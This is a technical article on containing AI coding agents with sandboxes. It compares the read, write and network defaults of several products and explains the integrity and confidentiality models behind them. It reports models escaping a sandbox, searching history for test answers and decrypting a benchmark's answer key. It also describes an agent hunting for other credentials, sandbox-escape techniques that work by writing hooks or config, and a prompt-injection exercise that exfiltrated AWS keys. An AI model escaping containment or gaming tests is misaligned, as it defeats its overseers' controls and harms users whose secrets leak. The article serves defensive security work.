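# Integrity and confidentiality in containing AI agents on personal machines

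## Two kinds of harm from an agent that runs as its user

An AI agent on a personal computer is a language model joined to a program that lets it read files, run commands and use the network. Most such agents are coding assistants, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but they can do more than write code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes an assistant that can help with anything a person can do from the command line. Containing an agent means limiting what it can reach, usually with a sandbox, which is a boundary on what a process can read, write and connect to. The operating system usually enforces this boundary, but a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can also do so. An agent can change or destroy things its user wanted left alone, which is a failure of integrity, and it can read secrets and pass them to someone else, which is a failure of confidentiality.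 Many sandboxes have strict controls against one of these failures and lax controls against the other.

### What happens when an agent runs a command

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the program that runs the model and acts on its output. According to Anthropic's Claude Code glossary, the harness supplies the file access, the shell, the permission checks and the loop that chains actions together. Writers disagree on whether the agent and the harness are separate. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* uses "agent" for the loop that calls the model and "harness" for the software around it, while *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses the two words interchangeably. For containment, it makes most sense to count the model and harness together as the agent, because both are needed to turn a sentence in a prompt into a change on a disk.

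Bolin, who works on Codex at OpenAI, describes the loop. The harness builds a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on the working directory and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with particular arguments. If the tool is the shell, the harness starts a new process on the local machine, appends its output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

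The text that the model receives is its context, and with a hosted model the context travels to the provider's servers on every pass through the loop. It is easy to miss what this implies. Whatever a command prints, the harness sends off the machine with the next request, and since Codex resends the conversation so far each time, the same text goes out again with later ones. (Codex also works with other compatible model servers, so a user who runs a model locally can avoid this.)

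On a developer's laptop, for example, the project folder holds source code and a `.env` file, a plain text settings file that includes a database password. Outside that folder, the home directory holds an SSH private key, which the developer uses to log in to remote machines and the code-hosting service GitHub, and an AWS credentials file, which gives access to an Amazon cloud account. The shell has an environment variable, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, that command-line tools use to access GitHub. A browser is open and logged in to the developer's email. The developer asks the agent to fix a failing test and push a branch. The agent runs the test, reads the error, opens a few source files, edits one, reruns the test and pushes the result.

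All of those commands run under the developer's account. An operating system decides access mainly by user account, and a new process normally runs under the same account as the process that started it and receives a copy of its environment variables. When the test runner opens a file, the system checks whether the developer's account may open it, regardless of whether the developer typed the command or a model proposed it. The test runner can therefore open the SSH key as well as the project folder it needs, and its environment variables already include the GitHub token.

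NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from the company's AI red team (a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses), traces the risk to this inheritance of the user's permissions. Checks inside the harness do not remove the risk, because a harness can inspect a tool call before running it but cannot control what the resulting process does. Running a test suite, for example, runs whatever code the tests contain.

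### How the two failures differ

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it and unauthorised denial of its use. Confidentiality protects against release, so that only people entitled to information can read or receive it. Integrity protects files, settings and systems against unauthorised change. Sandhu, of George Mason University, gives the example of a payroll system, where confidentiality stops employees from finding out the boss's salary, integrity stops them from raising their own, and denial of use means that paychecks arrive late. On a laptop, denial of use mostly follows from unwanted changes such as deletions, so it can be treated together with integrity.

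"Unauthorised" needs a careful definition, because the operating system permits everything the agent does on the laptop. Saltzer and Schroeder define the word by the wishes of the person who controls the information, and they warn that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. By that standard, an agent that opens the AWS file while fixing a test has already acted without authorisation, although no permission check failed.

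Suppose that the agent deletes the project folder by mistake. The developer notices, restores the folder from a backup and loses a morning's work. Suppose instead that a command copies the SSH key to a stranger's server. The key file is unchanged and the developer's logins still work. Restoring a backup brings back the same key, which the stranger also has. The copy stays usable until the developer revokes the key at every service that accepts it, and nothing prompts the developer to do so. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that once hostile content has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. An ordinary key file gives the developer no control over copies that have been released. Saltzer and Schroeder considered systems that keep some control over information after its release, but found them rare and incomplete.

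Many changes are hard to reverse, so the contrast has limits. Claude Code takes snapshots of files before it edits them, but according to Anthropic's glossary, rewinding to a snapshot undoes a shell command's changes to a file only if the agent had already used its editing tools on that file. A backup of the laptop cannot restore a cloud database that the agent deleted.

Each failure can also lead to the other. NVIDIA points out that the shell executes its startup files automatically, and that a changed setting in a Git configuration file can redirect sensitive data to an attacker, so one bad write may lead to a theft later. A thief with the GitHub token may also be able to alter the code. Limits on writing therefore help protect confidentiality, but they don't stop a command that reads the key and sends it.

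A program can corrupt data without reading anything, but it cannot leak a secret without reading it, a point made in Purdue University's *Integrity* lecture notes. This helps the defender, because if the agent and the processes it starts have no way to obtain the SSH key, they cannot disclose it through a later mistake.

### Where secrets lie on a personal machine

Here, a secret is data whose disclosure gives access to something. NVIDIA lists SSH keys, the AWS directory, `.env` files and environment variables as common places for secrets on developers' machines. It adds that sandboxed processes can often access these secrets even when the task doesn't need them. An ordinary laptop has several more such places.

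| Place | What is there | What a copy gives its holder |
|---|---|---|
| SSH directory | Private keys, sometimes under a passphrase | Login to servers and code hosts |
| Cloud credential files | Access keys, as in the AWS file | Use of the cloud account, within the key's permissions |
| Project `.env` files | Database passwords, API keys | Use of the services the project depends on |
| Environment variables | Tokens such as `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Whatever the token permits |
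| Command-line tool logins | Tokens that tools save after the user logs in | Whatever the tool could do for the user |
| Keychain | Passwords and keys in encrypted storage | Access to many services at once |
| Browser cookies | Proof of a session already under way | The logged-in account, often with no password or second factor |
| Saved browser passwords | Logins for many sites | The same accounts, for as long as the passwords stand |

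The protection against a process reading the secret varies from row to row. The `.env` file is usually plain text and sits in the one folder the agent must read to do its job. A keychain encrypts its contents and may ask the user before releasing an item. Browsers usually encrypt saved passwords too, but often with a key available to the logged-in account, which protects them better against a stolen disk than against another program running as the same user. People who hold cryptocurrency may also have wallet keys on the machine. Starknet, a blockchain network, warns that a hijacked agent can take these keys, which more or less amounts to taking the money.

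Agents can also add to the sensitive data on a machine. According to Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code keeps a transcript of each session in the user's home directory, so if a command prints a password, a second copy may end up on disk.

The task on the laptop needs very little of this. The test may need the database password, and the push needs either the SSH key or the GitHub token, but the task doesn't need the AWS file or the browser. Even for the push, Git only needs to be able to use the credential, and its text doesn't need to be in the model's context.

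### User error, model misbehaviour and outside attack

Anthropic sorts the risks of its own agents by who or what initiates the harm. Users can do so out of malice, but also out of carelessness, when they run a destructive command they do not understand or ask the agent to bypass a check that annoys them. The developer with the laptop might paste the whole AWS file into the conversation to get help with an error message, which would disclose it to the model's provider without any attacker being involved.

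Model misbehaviour is harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and identified the benchmark they were running on and decrypted its answer key. Better models do not eliminate the problem, because although they misread situations less often, they are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. For example, an agent whose push fails for lack of permission might search the home directory for another credential that works.

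Outside attackers can target the harness with conventional exploits or use prompt injection, which is text that gets an agent to follow instructions its user did not intend. The text usually arrives in material that the agent reads as part of its work. NVIDIA lists such material as malicious repositories and pull requests, Git histories, the instruction files that projects supply for agents, and responses from external tools. The user may also paste in a stranger's prompt without seeing what is wrong with it.

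The attack is possible because, in the loop Bolin describes, the harness appends tool output to the same prompt that carries the user's request, and the model works from the whole prompt. Codex labels messages with roles, some of which carry more weight than others, but this weighting only makes some outputs more likely and cannot rule any out. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as a blurring of the boundary between data and instructions. It also explains that the stakes are higher with agents, because an injection that would make a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent with tools run code or send out data.

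Each of these causes can produce either kind of harm. The cause matters less for the design of a boundary than for the damage afterwards. Anthropic argues that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whatever the cause. But if a secret does leak, a careless read by the agent leaves it with the model's provider and perhaps in a transcript, while a successful attack gives it to someone who intends to use it.

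### Two sets of rules that run in opposite directions

Researchers working for the US military gave both goals a mathematical form in the 1970s. Bell and LaPadula (1973) began the work on confidentiality in *Secure Computer Systems*. Biba (1977) restated the resulting rules in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* and added a matching set for integrity. In these models a subject is something active, such as a running process, and an object is something passive, such as a file. Every subject *s* and object *o* has a secrecy level, *sl*, an integrity level, *il*, or both.

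| | *s* may read *o* only if | *s* may write *o* only if |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula (confidentiality) | *sl(o)* ≤ *sl(s)* | *sl(s)* ≤ *sl(o)* |
| Biba, strict policy (integrity) | *il(s)* ≤ *il(o)* | *il(o)* ≤ *il(s)* |

Under Bell-LaPadula, a process reads at or below its own secrecy level and writes at or above it, so information never moves to a less secret level. Under Biba, which reverses both rules, a process reads at or above its own integrity level and writes at or below it. If a process reads one file and writes to another, the second file's integrity level is therefore no higher than the first's. The same holds along any chain of processes and files, so information never moves from a less trustworthy source to a more trustworthy place.

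The SSH key shows that neither set of rules provides the other's protection. The agent gets a low confidentiality level because nobody has cleared it for secrets, and a low integrity level because it reads text from the internet. The key file gets a high level on both scales. Bell-LaPadula then stops the agent from reading the key but lets it overwrite the key. Biba does the reverse, so a machine that enforced only the integrity rules would let the agent copy the key.

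Biba argues that a single level per file, however carefully chosen, cannot protect both confidentiality and integrity. His example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many harmless programs need to read the database, but military logistics depends on its accuracy, so everyone should be able to read it and almost no one should be able to change it. No single secrecy level gives that result. Biba mentions a stricter version of the confidentiality rules, under which a process may write only at exactly its own level. That version would protect the SSH key in the example above from being overwritten, but it still fails for shared data like the route database. He proposes enforcing the confidentiality and integrity rules together, with two separate levels for everything.

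The strict integrity rules forbid a process from reading anything less trustworthy than itself. For an agent trusted to edit the project, this would block indirect prompt injection, but it would also rule out most web pages and bug reports, which the agent needs for a good part of its work. Biba considered letting a process read such material and lowering its integrity level afterwards, but found that programs would then lose the right to modify files they needed and could not regain it without a restart.

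For settings where the strict rules are too cumbersome, Biba offered a looser "ring policy", which keeps the limit on writing but allows reading at any level. Many agent sandboxes restrict access in much the same way. Biba acknowledged that the ring policy stops only direct sabotage, and that a process that reads untrustworthy material must check it itself. His subject was integrity, so he had no reason to consider that open reading also threatens confidentiality. On the laptop, it puts the SSH key, the AWS file and the `.env` file within the agent's reach.

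## What common sandboxes let an agent read, write and send

Most sandboxes for coding agents apply something close to Biba's ring policy to shell commands, and they also limit network connections. When a sandbox doesn't restrict reading, it keeps secrets on the machine mainly through the network limit.

### How the operating system wraps a command

Without a sandbox, the harness starts the developer's test runner directly, but with one, it starts a small launcher and gives it the command and a policy based on the harness's settings and the current project folder. The launcher applies the policy and then starts the test runner under it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks each attempt to open a file or a connection against both the policy and the developer's ordinary permissions. A forbidden attempt fails with an error such as "Operation not permitted".

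On macOS, the launcher is `sandbox-exec`, and the built-in Seatbelt framework enforces a text profile of rules that allow or deny operations on particular paths. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026) reproduces a profile that Claude Code generated for a test folder. Many of its rules deny writing to Claude Code's own settings, shell startup files, or Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments. Most of these rules come in pairs, one for the file at the top of the project and one for files of the same name in any subfolder. Other rules stop a command from removing the folders above a protected file, all the way up to `/Users`, presumably so that it can't move a parent folder aside and put a different one in its place.

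Linux has no single counterpart to Seatbelt, so products combine several parts. Claude Code, Codex and Zed (a code editor with its own agent) use a launcher called bubblewrap. It relies on namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of part of the system, such as the file tree or the network. In the simplest case Zed describes, bubblewrap creates a namespace, mounts the machine's real root folder in it read-only, and runs the command there. Without that mount, the namespace would contain no programs and the command would fail. Mounting the whole disk read-only protects every file from changes but doesn't hide any of them. The harness can then mount the project folder on top as writable, and mount protected parts of it, such as `.git`, on top of that as read-only again.

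Linux products also use two other kernel features, Landlock and seccomp. Landlock lets a process give up access to all files outside listed paths, and NVIDIA describes it as a control that applies below ordinary Unix permissions. Seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel, so it can stop a process from opening certain kinds of connection. Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) found that Codex on Linux used Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. By July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex used bubblewrap with seccomp and kept Landlock as a fallback. The Cursor code editor uses Landlock as its main mechanism and bubblewrap as the fallback, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*.

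A sandbox's restrictions apply to every process that a sandboxed command starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives Git, package managers and test runners as examples. This inheritance is the main advantage of sandboxes over permission rules, which the harness applies to the text of a proposed command. Zed points out that a rule against Git commands does little to stop an agent that is determined to run Git, because the agent can run it from a script or another program. A sandbox that makes `.git` read-only prevents Git from changing that directory, however Git starts.

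A running command cannot loosen its own limits. Anthropic says that if the developer edits Claude Code's file lists during a session, the new lists apply from the next command. OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, locks its file rules when it creates the sandbox. NVIDIA says that only the network rules can be changed while the sandbox is running.

On Linux, the sandbox decides which files to protect when it starts, so Zed's *Sandboxing* warns that an agent with write access to a folder that isn't yet a Git repository could create an unprotected `.git` there. Claude Code handles this by putting an empty read-only file at any protected path where nothing exists yet, and removing it after the command ends. Another process could also replace a folder the user has approved with a link to somewhere else just before the launcher mounts it. Zed says that its sandbox detects the switch and refuses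 to run the command.

### How the sandbox controls network traffic

A rule such as "GitHub only" is written in terms of hostnames, but the kernel mostly deals with numeric addresses. Sandboxes therefore usually block every direct connection and leave open one path to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards the connections it accepts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code on Linux runs the command in a network namespace with no connection to the real network, and a relay program called socat carries its traffic to the proxy. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. Claude Code also sets environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which many tools read to find the proxy.

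When a package manager requests a host, the proxy compares the hostname with its lists of allowed and denied domains. It also refuses most names that resolve only to the machine's own addresses, because connecting to them could expose local services. By default it does not decrypt the traffic, so it can check which host a command requests but not what the command sends. Some programs, including plain `ssh` and most database drivers, ignore the proxy variables, so they cannot connect even to an allowed host.

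Codex blocks all network access by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of June 2026, warns that enabling network access gives commands unrestricted direct connections unless the user also enables a separate proxy feature, which is off by default.

Programs on the same machine can also communicate through Unix sockets, which can let a sandboxed command bypass both file and network limits. For example, a command that can reach the socket of Docker, the container service, can use Docker to act outside the sandbox. Zed blocks sandboxed commands from opening Unix sockets. On Linux, Claude Code does this only if the user has installed an optional seccomp filter.

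### Defaults in 2026

Some harnesses have no operating-system sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses. Their safety controls ranged from limits on cost and number of steps, in a research harness of about 100 lines, to Codex's combination of policy rules, a model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox on three platforms.

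The table gives the defaults of six products on the dates shown. The entry for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, covers the macOS sandbox and is based on Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*. The OpenShell entry is based on NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference*, which describes a preview version. The read, write and network columns show what a command can do inside the sandbox, even where the user must first turn the sandbox on.

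| Product | Source and date | On by default? | Reads | Writes | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic, October 2026 | No | Nearly the whole computer, with no built-in list of credentials to hide | Working directory, a temporary folder, folders the user adds | No domains allowed in advance |
| Codex | OpenAI, June 2026 | Yes | Nearly the whole computer | Workspace and temporary folders, except `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | Off |
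| Zed | Zed, August 2026 | Yes, from release 1.14 | Most of the filesystem | Open project folders except Git metadata, and a temporary location | Blocked until the user approves access |
| Cursor | Cursor, November 2026 | Yes, for shell commands | Files inside and outside the workspace | Workspace and temporary folders, except protected settings | A built-in list of domains, including `github.com` |
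| Gemini CLI on macOS | Google, August 2026 | No | Broad | Project folder | Open |
| OpenShell | NVIDIA, March 2026 | Yes | Declared paths only | Declared paths such as `/sandbox` | Declared destinations only |

In May 2026, Plaskett independently found that Claude Code's command-line version ran without a sandbox by default and that Cursor's editor ran with one. Even when a user turns a sandbox on, it may not run. If a required package is missing, or the machine runs native Windows, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user changes a setting to make it exit instead. Zed may also run a command unprotected when bubblewrap doesn't work, with a warning in the output. Bubblewrap can easily fail on recent versions of Ubuntu, which restrict the namespaces it needs because attackers have misused them. On macOS, Codex instead refuses to run a command if Seatbelt cannot enforce the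 chosen policy.

The names of Codex's built-in permission profiles could mislead someone worried about secrets. `:read-only` prevents changes, `:workspace` allows them in the project and temporary folders, and `:danger-full-access` removes the sandbox. Neither `:read-only` nor `:workspace` hides the rest of the disk. OpenAI's example of a profile that does hide it adds a rule to `:workspace` denying access to the root folder. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for Codex users, reported in April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything on the computer whatever the configuration. OpenAI's profile documentation from July is newer but still labels the feature as beta, so a user who depends on a rule to block reading should test it.

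Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* states that `~/.ssh` is always readable under "system", the default setting for reads. Since 1 October 2026, users have been able to choose a narrower setting. Gemini CLI's default macOS profile is looser still, because it allows both broad reading and open network access. Its container option on other systems gives the sandbox access to only the project folder unless the user adds more. Google also documents a separate sandbox for individual tool calls and explains how to turn it off, but does not state whether it is on by default.

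OpenShell's policy is an allow list, so the agent can't reach any path that the policy does not declare. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox prevents AI agents from accessing SSH keys* (2026) notes that the default policy leaves out `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`. The sandbox hides undeclared files whether or not the agent recognises them as secret, but someone has to declare everything the agent needs. In March 2026 the default policy covered Claude Code fully, but the proxy denied Codex's calls to its own model until the user supplied a complete custom policy.

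NVIDIA also claims that an agent cannot get around the file limits through "container escape attempts". That claim is too strong for any protection that relies on a kernel. Zed is more cautious about its sandbox and warns that operating systems and Zed's own code may contain bugs. OpenShell has a setting that determines whether Landlock is required or applied on a best-effort basis, so the strength of the file limits can depend on the machine and the configuration.

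### What runs outside the boundary

In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading, editing and writing files run outside it, as do the tools that fetch and search the web. Permission rules control these tools instead, so the file-reading tool may still be able to read an SSH directory that the user has hidden from sandboxed commands. Hooks, which are commands that the user sets to run automatically at certain points, also run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. The same is true of local MCP servers, which give the agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and language servers, which analyse code for an editor or agent. If Claude controls the screen, it works on the real desktop. Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, virtual machine or separate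 sandbox to put these parts behind one boundary.

Zed sandboxes its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools, but not the agent's file-editing tool, MCP servers, external agents that the user connects, language servers, extensions, ordinary terminal tabs or the built-in Git client. Codex sandboxes built-in file operations and spawned commands, but has separate controls for app connectors, MCP servers and browser or screen use. Cursor sandboxes terminal commands, and its read-access setting also governs the agent's own file reads and searches. MCP tool calls and web fetches go through Cursor's approval system instead. OpenShell runs the agent program itself inside the sandbox, so its network policy has to allow connections to the model provider.

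These gaps matter even if the agent can only write inside the project, because other programs may later run what it writes. Zed's example is a build script that the agent adds and the developer then runs in an ordinary, unrestricted terminal. A language server may run project code without the developer doing anything. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor protect particular settings and Git files inside the project for a related reason. According to Anthropic, a command that could edit Claude Code's settings could grant itself permissions or add a hook that runs outside the sandbox. No product can write-protect every file that might later run, because the agent has to be able to edit code.

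Commands can also leave the sandbox through a built-in escalation path. Plaskett found such a path in every coding agent reviewed. These paths exist because some legitimate commands don't work under the sandbox's restrictions. In Claude Code, when a command fails, the model can ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, the user normally sees a prompt that marks the command as unsandboxed, but the retry runs without a prompt if a permission rule already allows that command. In the mode that bypasses permission checks, the retry normally runs without a prompt, and connections to new hosts are allowed by default.

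### The laptop under Claude Code's defaults

Suppose the developer's laptop runs Linux, and the developer has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, installed the packages it needs, and left the other settings alone. The working directory is the project folder. Under the October 2026 defaults, a sandboxed command has the following access.

| Secret | Can a command read it? | Can a command change it? |
|---|---|---|
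| Database password in the project's `.env` file | Yes | Yes, because the file is in the working directory |
| SSH private key | Yes | No |
| AWS credentials file | Yes | No |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | Yes, in its own environment | Only the command's own copy |
| Browser cookies and saved passwords | The stored files, which browsers usually encrypt | No |

In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, a command that reads the SSH key can run without a prompt, because the harness relies on the sandbox to contain the command. So the developer may not notice if the agent opens the key while fixing a test.

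The rules for sending are the same for all five secrets. At the start of the session no domain is on the allow list, so a command cannot send any of them over the network without approval. When the push needs to reach GitHub, Claude Code prompts the developer to approve the host. The developer does, and GitHub stays open to sandboxed commands for the rest of the session. A later command could send the AWS file there too, because the proxy checks the host and not the content. The network rules also don't cover the harness's own requests, so a secret that a command prints still reaches the model's provider.

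The test also needs a database, but on Linux each sandboxed command has its own private `localhost`, the address that programs use to reach services on the same machine. The test therefore can't connect directly to a database running elsewhere on the laptop. If the database is on another machine, most database drivers fail because they ignore the proxy. Anthropic suggests running the command that needs the database outside the sandbox. The test then works, but its code, which the agent can edit, has the developer's full access to files and the network. Anthropic recommends a rule that asks for approval on each run, and advises the developer to review the script when prompted.

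On Linux, the push over SSH can work inside the sandbox once the developer has approved the host. But the sandbox can block the socket to `ssh-agent`, a program that holds unlocked keys and uses them on request. Git may then need to read the private key from its file, so hiding that file could break the push. On macOS, a push over SSH fails inside the sandbox even with the host approved, so the developer has to switch to HTTPS with a token or let Git's network commands run outside the sandbox.

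Other sandboxes' defaults differ mainly in where a command could send what it read. Codex would let a command read the SSH key but give it no network access until the developer approved it. In Cursor, a sandboxed command could read the key and connect to GitHub without asking the developer about the host, because `github.com` is on the built-in list of allowed hosts. Under Gemini CLI's default macOS profile, a command could send the key to any server. In OpenShell, a command couldn't read the SSH key, the AWS file or the browser data unless the user declared their folders, but it could still read the `.env` file if the developer put it in the sandbox with the rest of the project.

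## Why so many sandboxes restrict writing and leave reading open

Most of the products compared so far let a sandboxed command read the developer's SSH key but not change it. The people who build sandboxes give several reasons: ordinary programs read from all over the disk, carelessly granted write access can let a command undo the sandbox, blocking network access should keep secrets on the machine, and strict limits push users to turn the protection off. Only some of these reasons come from technical limits, and the rest are decisions about what kind of product to build.

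### Programs read from many places and write to few

If the failing test on the laptop is written in Python, the interpreter loads system libraries, security certificates and installed packages to run it, some of them from hidden folders in the home directory. Git reads the developer's name and preferences from another file there. The test run writes much less, perhaps a cache and a few temporary files. A sandbox designer can list in advance where the agent needs to write, but not everywhere it needs to read, because that depends on what each developer has installed.

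*Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (Wiesen) explains why OpenAI rejected AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, for Codex. AppContainer suits apps whose makers know exactly what the apps need to access, whereas Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever else the agent decides it needs. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions based on building one harness and testing ten others, describes the same trade-off. Allowing everything except listed items works with most tools but leaves many holes, while denying everything except listed items is strong but breaks name lookup, databases and container sockets. Hiding just Git's global configuration file can make every Git command fail.

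This is a good reason to leave system folders readable, since they hold few personal secrets, but a weaker reason to leave the whole home directory readable. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a runtime for coding agents whose Linux sandbox mounts an empty folder over every home directory. The sandbox then puts back, read-only, the folders that hold compilers and packages, such as those for Rust, but leaves out the file where Rust's package manager keeps its login token. System folders stay readable, so most tools still find what they need. In July 2026 OpenAI documented a similar example profile that lets Codex read only the project and the minimal set of system paths that common developer tools need.

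In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how security limits affect an agent's success rate and costs. They ran twelve combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks, first with no limits, then without administrator (root) rights, and then under a strict policy that also made most of the filesystem read-only and limited network destinations. Under the strict policy, every combination solved fewer tasks and cost more per task. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, and Grok 4.5's costs rose the most, by 167.3%.

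These results are little help in judging how much hiding files would hurt performance, because even the strict policy left the home directory readable. The two models with results at every level also had their largest drop in success rate when they lost root rights. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate fell from 71.9% to 56.6% without root, and only a little further, to 53.9%, under the strict policy. Grok 4.5's fell from 82.0% to 73.0%, then rose to 74.9%. Nobody told the agents about the limits in advance, which may have made the drops larger.

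The problem is harder when a program needs a file that the agent shouldn't see. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that works on a fluid-flow solver containing a research group's confidential models. The compiler has to open the model files to build the solver, but if the agent reads them, their contents leave the machine with the agent's context. The compiler runs under the same account as the agent and is a child process of the agent's shell. The container, the permission rules and the sandbox can check an account, a path or the text of a command, but none of them can identify which program is reading the file.

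The developer's laptop has the same problem. The test needs the password in the `.env` file, and Git may need the SSH key, so a rule that hides either file from the agent's commands also hides it from the tool that needs it. Roy's conclusion applies to an ordinary user, but an administrator on Linux can load a kernel policy that gives each program different access. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a design that moves the check out of the agent's process. The agent cannot open even its own project files, and a separate program performs and records every read. This is slower than direct access, but it lets the policy cover every sensitive read.

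### Write limits protect the sandbox itself

A file that the agent writes inside the sandbox may later run outside it with the developer's full access, as in Zed's example of a build script. Several other kinds of file carry the same risk.

| What the agent writes | What may later run it outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Harness settings that define a hook | The harness, when the hook's moment comes |
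| A Git hook | Git, for example at the next commit |
| A shell startup file | Each new terminal |
| An editor's task file | The editor, after it loads the project |
| The Python interpreter in a project's own environment | An editor extension that searches for interpreters |
| A build script | The developer, at the next build |

Permission rules don't close this gap. A developer might let the agent make Git commits without asking because a commit seems harmless, but *Why sandboxing coding agents is harder than you think* points out that an agent that can also write a commit hook can then run anything. Zed gives a less obvious example, in which an agent that can't touch the project's own Git data could still create a second repository inside the project and control its settings. Some shell prompts run Git every time they appear, so the developer could trigger the agent's code by opening a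 terminal in that repository's folder.

Sandboxes respond with protected paths, which are files and folders that stay read-only even inside a folder the agent may write to. Anthropic lists four groups for Claude Code as of October 2026:

- the project's Claude Code settings, hooks, skills and MCP configuration, along with the same files in the folders above it
- shell startup files, editor folders, and Git's hooks and configuration in the project folder
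- files that would make the project folder itself look like a Git repository's internal data, so that Git would take settings from it
- most of Claude Code's own folder in the home directory

A user can't exempt any of these paths. The only way to lift the protection is to turn off the sandbox's file limits entirely.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws of this kind to Anthropic. Each let Claude Code run a stranger's code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the most direct case, Claude Code ran a hook from a downloaded repository's settings file at startup. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before processing any project settings.

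*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways past the boundaries of the coding tools Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In four of them, the agent wrote something in the project that a program outside the sandbox then ran. One of these four got around a rule that recognised Git's data by its usual folder name, because Git can keep that data under a different name. The vendors fixed five of the seven. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but considered them difficult to exploit.

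Write limits are therefore essential even for someone who only cares about secrets. If an agent can write a hook that runs outside the sandbox, the hook can read the SSH key whatever the sandbox's read rules are. Write limits also help enforce the read rules. Joshi notes that if a command can move a hidden login file to a readable folder, it can open the file there under a new name. These are reasons to restrict writes, but not to leave reads open, since a sandbox can protect its own settings and hide the SSH key too.

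### Relying on blocked network access

Many designers leave secrets readable because they expect limits on network access to keep those secrets on the machine. OpenAI's work on Windows shows how much this approach depends on the network limit. According to Wiesen, the first prototype needed no administrator rights and discouraged network use by pointing common tools at a dead address, but any program that ignored those settings could still connect. OpenAI considered this too risky, and the final version asks for administrator rights during setup so that Windows Firewall can block the connections. The company replaced the network limit but left read access unchanged.

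In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced Claude Code's sandbox, Anthropic promised that a compromised agent "can't steal your SSH keys". But the file limit it describes blocks changes outside the project folder, and it doesn't mention hiding the keys, so this promise also depends on the network limit.

The undated *Sandbox* page for koda, a small open-source coding agent, lists 19 credential folders, including those for SSH and AWS, that sandboxed commands can read but not change. It calls blocking credential reads without blocking network egress "security theater" because the model could get tokens in other ways, such as from environment variables, the output of other processes, or a tool that prints the user's login.

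Koda's criticism applies when another copy of the secret is within reach, but not to read limits in general. Hiding the file where GitHub's command-line tool keeps a token does little if the same token is in the `GITHUB_TOKEN` environment variable. But an SSH private key is usually in one file, and a command that can't read the key can't send it anywhere, even if the network is open. An open network makes hiding secrets more important because, as Joshi says, hiding them is then the only defence against sending them out.

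An exception in koda's design supports this. Koda blocks all access to the database that holds its API keys, because no sandboxed command has a legitimate use for them. A test run has no legitimate use for browser cookies either. Koda's developers list the sandbox's outbound network policy as a protection in one place, but elsewhere they describe egress limits as the proper fix and as separate work still to do. They openly accept the risk that a command could read a credential and send it out.

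If a sandbox blocks egress, open reading is much less dangerous, but a single control then protects every secret on the machine. Users approve hosts as they work, and permitted traffic can also carry secrets. In a related internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that told it, among routine setup steps, to send the AWS credentials file to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would reliably prevent this, and it named both egress controls and file limits that block access to the AWS folder.

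### How a read can become a write somewhere else

Koda's developers also defend open reading by arguing that a read can't change anything. They say that, at worst, the model sees something sensitive that the user can see too, which does no irreversible damage. But if the model is hosted, the text has already gone to the provider, and nobody can undo that disclosure.

A thief may also be able to use a secret to make changes, such as deleting a cloud database with the AWS credentials or altering the project's code with the GitHub token. The sandbox has then protected the files on the laptop but left the developer's more valuable systems open to changes. The laptop is also at risk, because if the thief adds malicious code to the repository and the developer downloads it and runs the tests outside the sandbox, that code runs with the developer's full access.

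Biba's integrity rules would let the agent read an SSH key on the laptop. The agent could then use the key to log in to a remote server and change files that are far more trustworthy than it is. Integrity rules enforced only on the laptop can't prevent that change, because it happens on the server.

File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic warns that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out files such as SSH keys, and that without file limits, it could tamper with the system to gain network access. Anthropic advises users who relax one kind of limit to check that they haven't also undone the other.

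### Friction and approval fatigue

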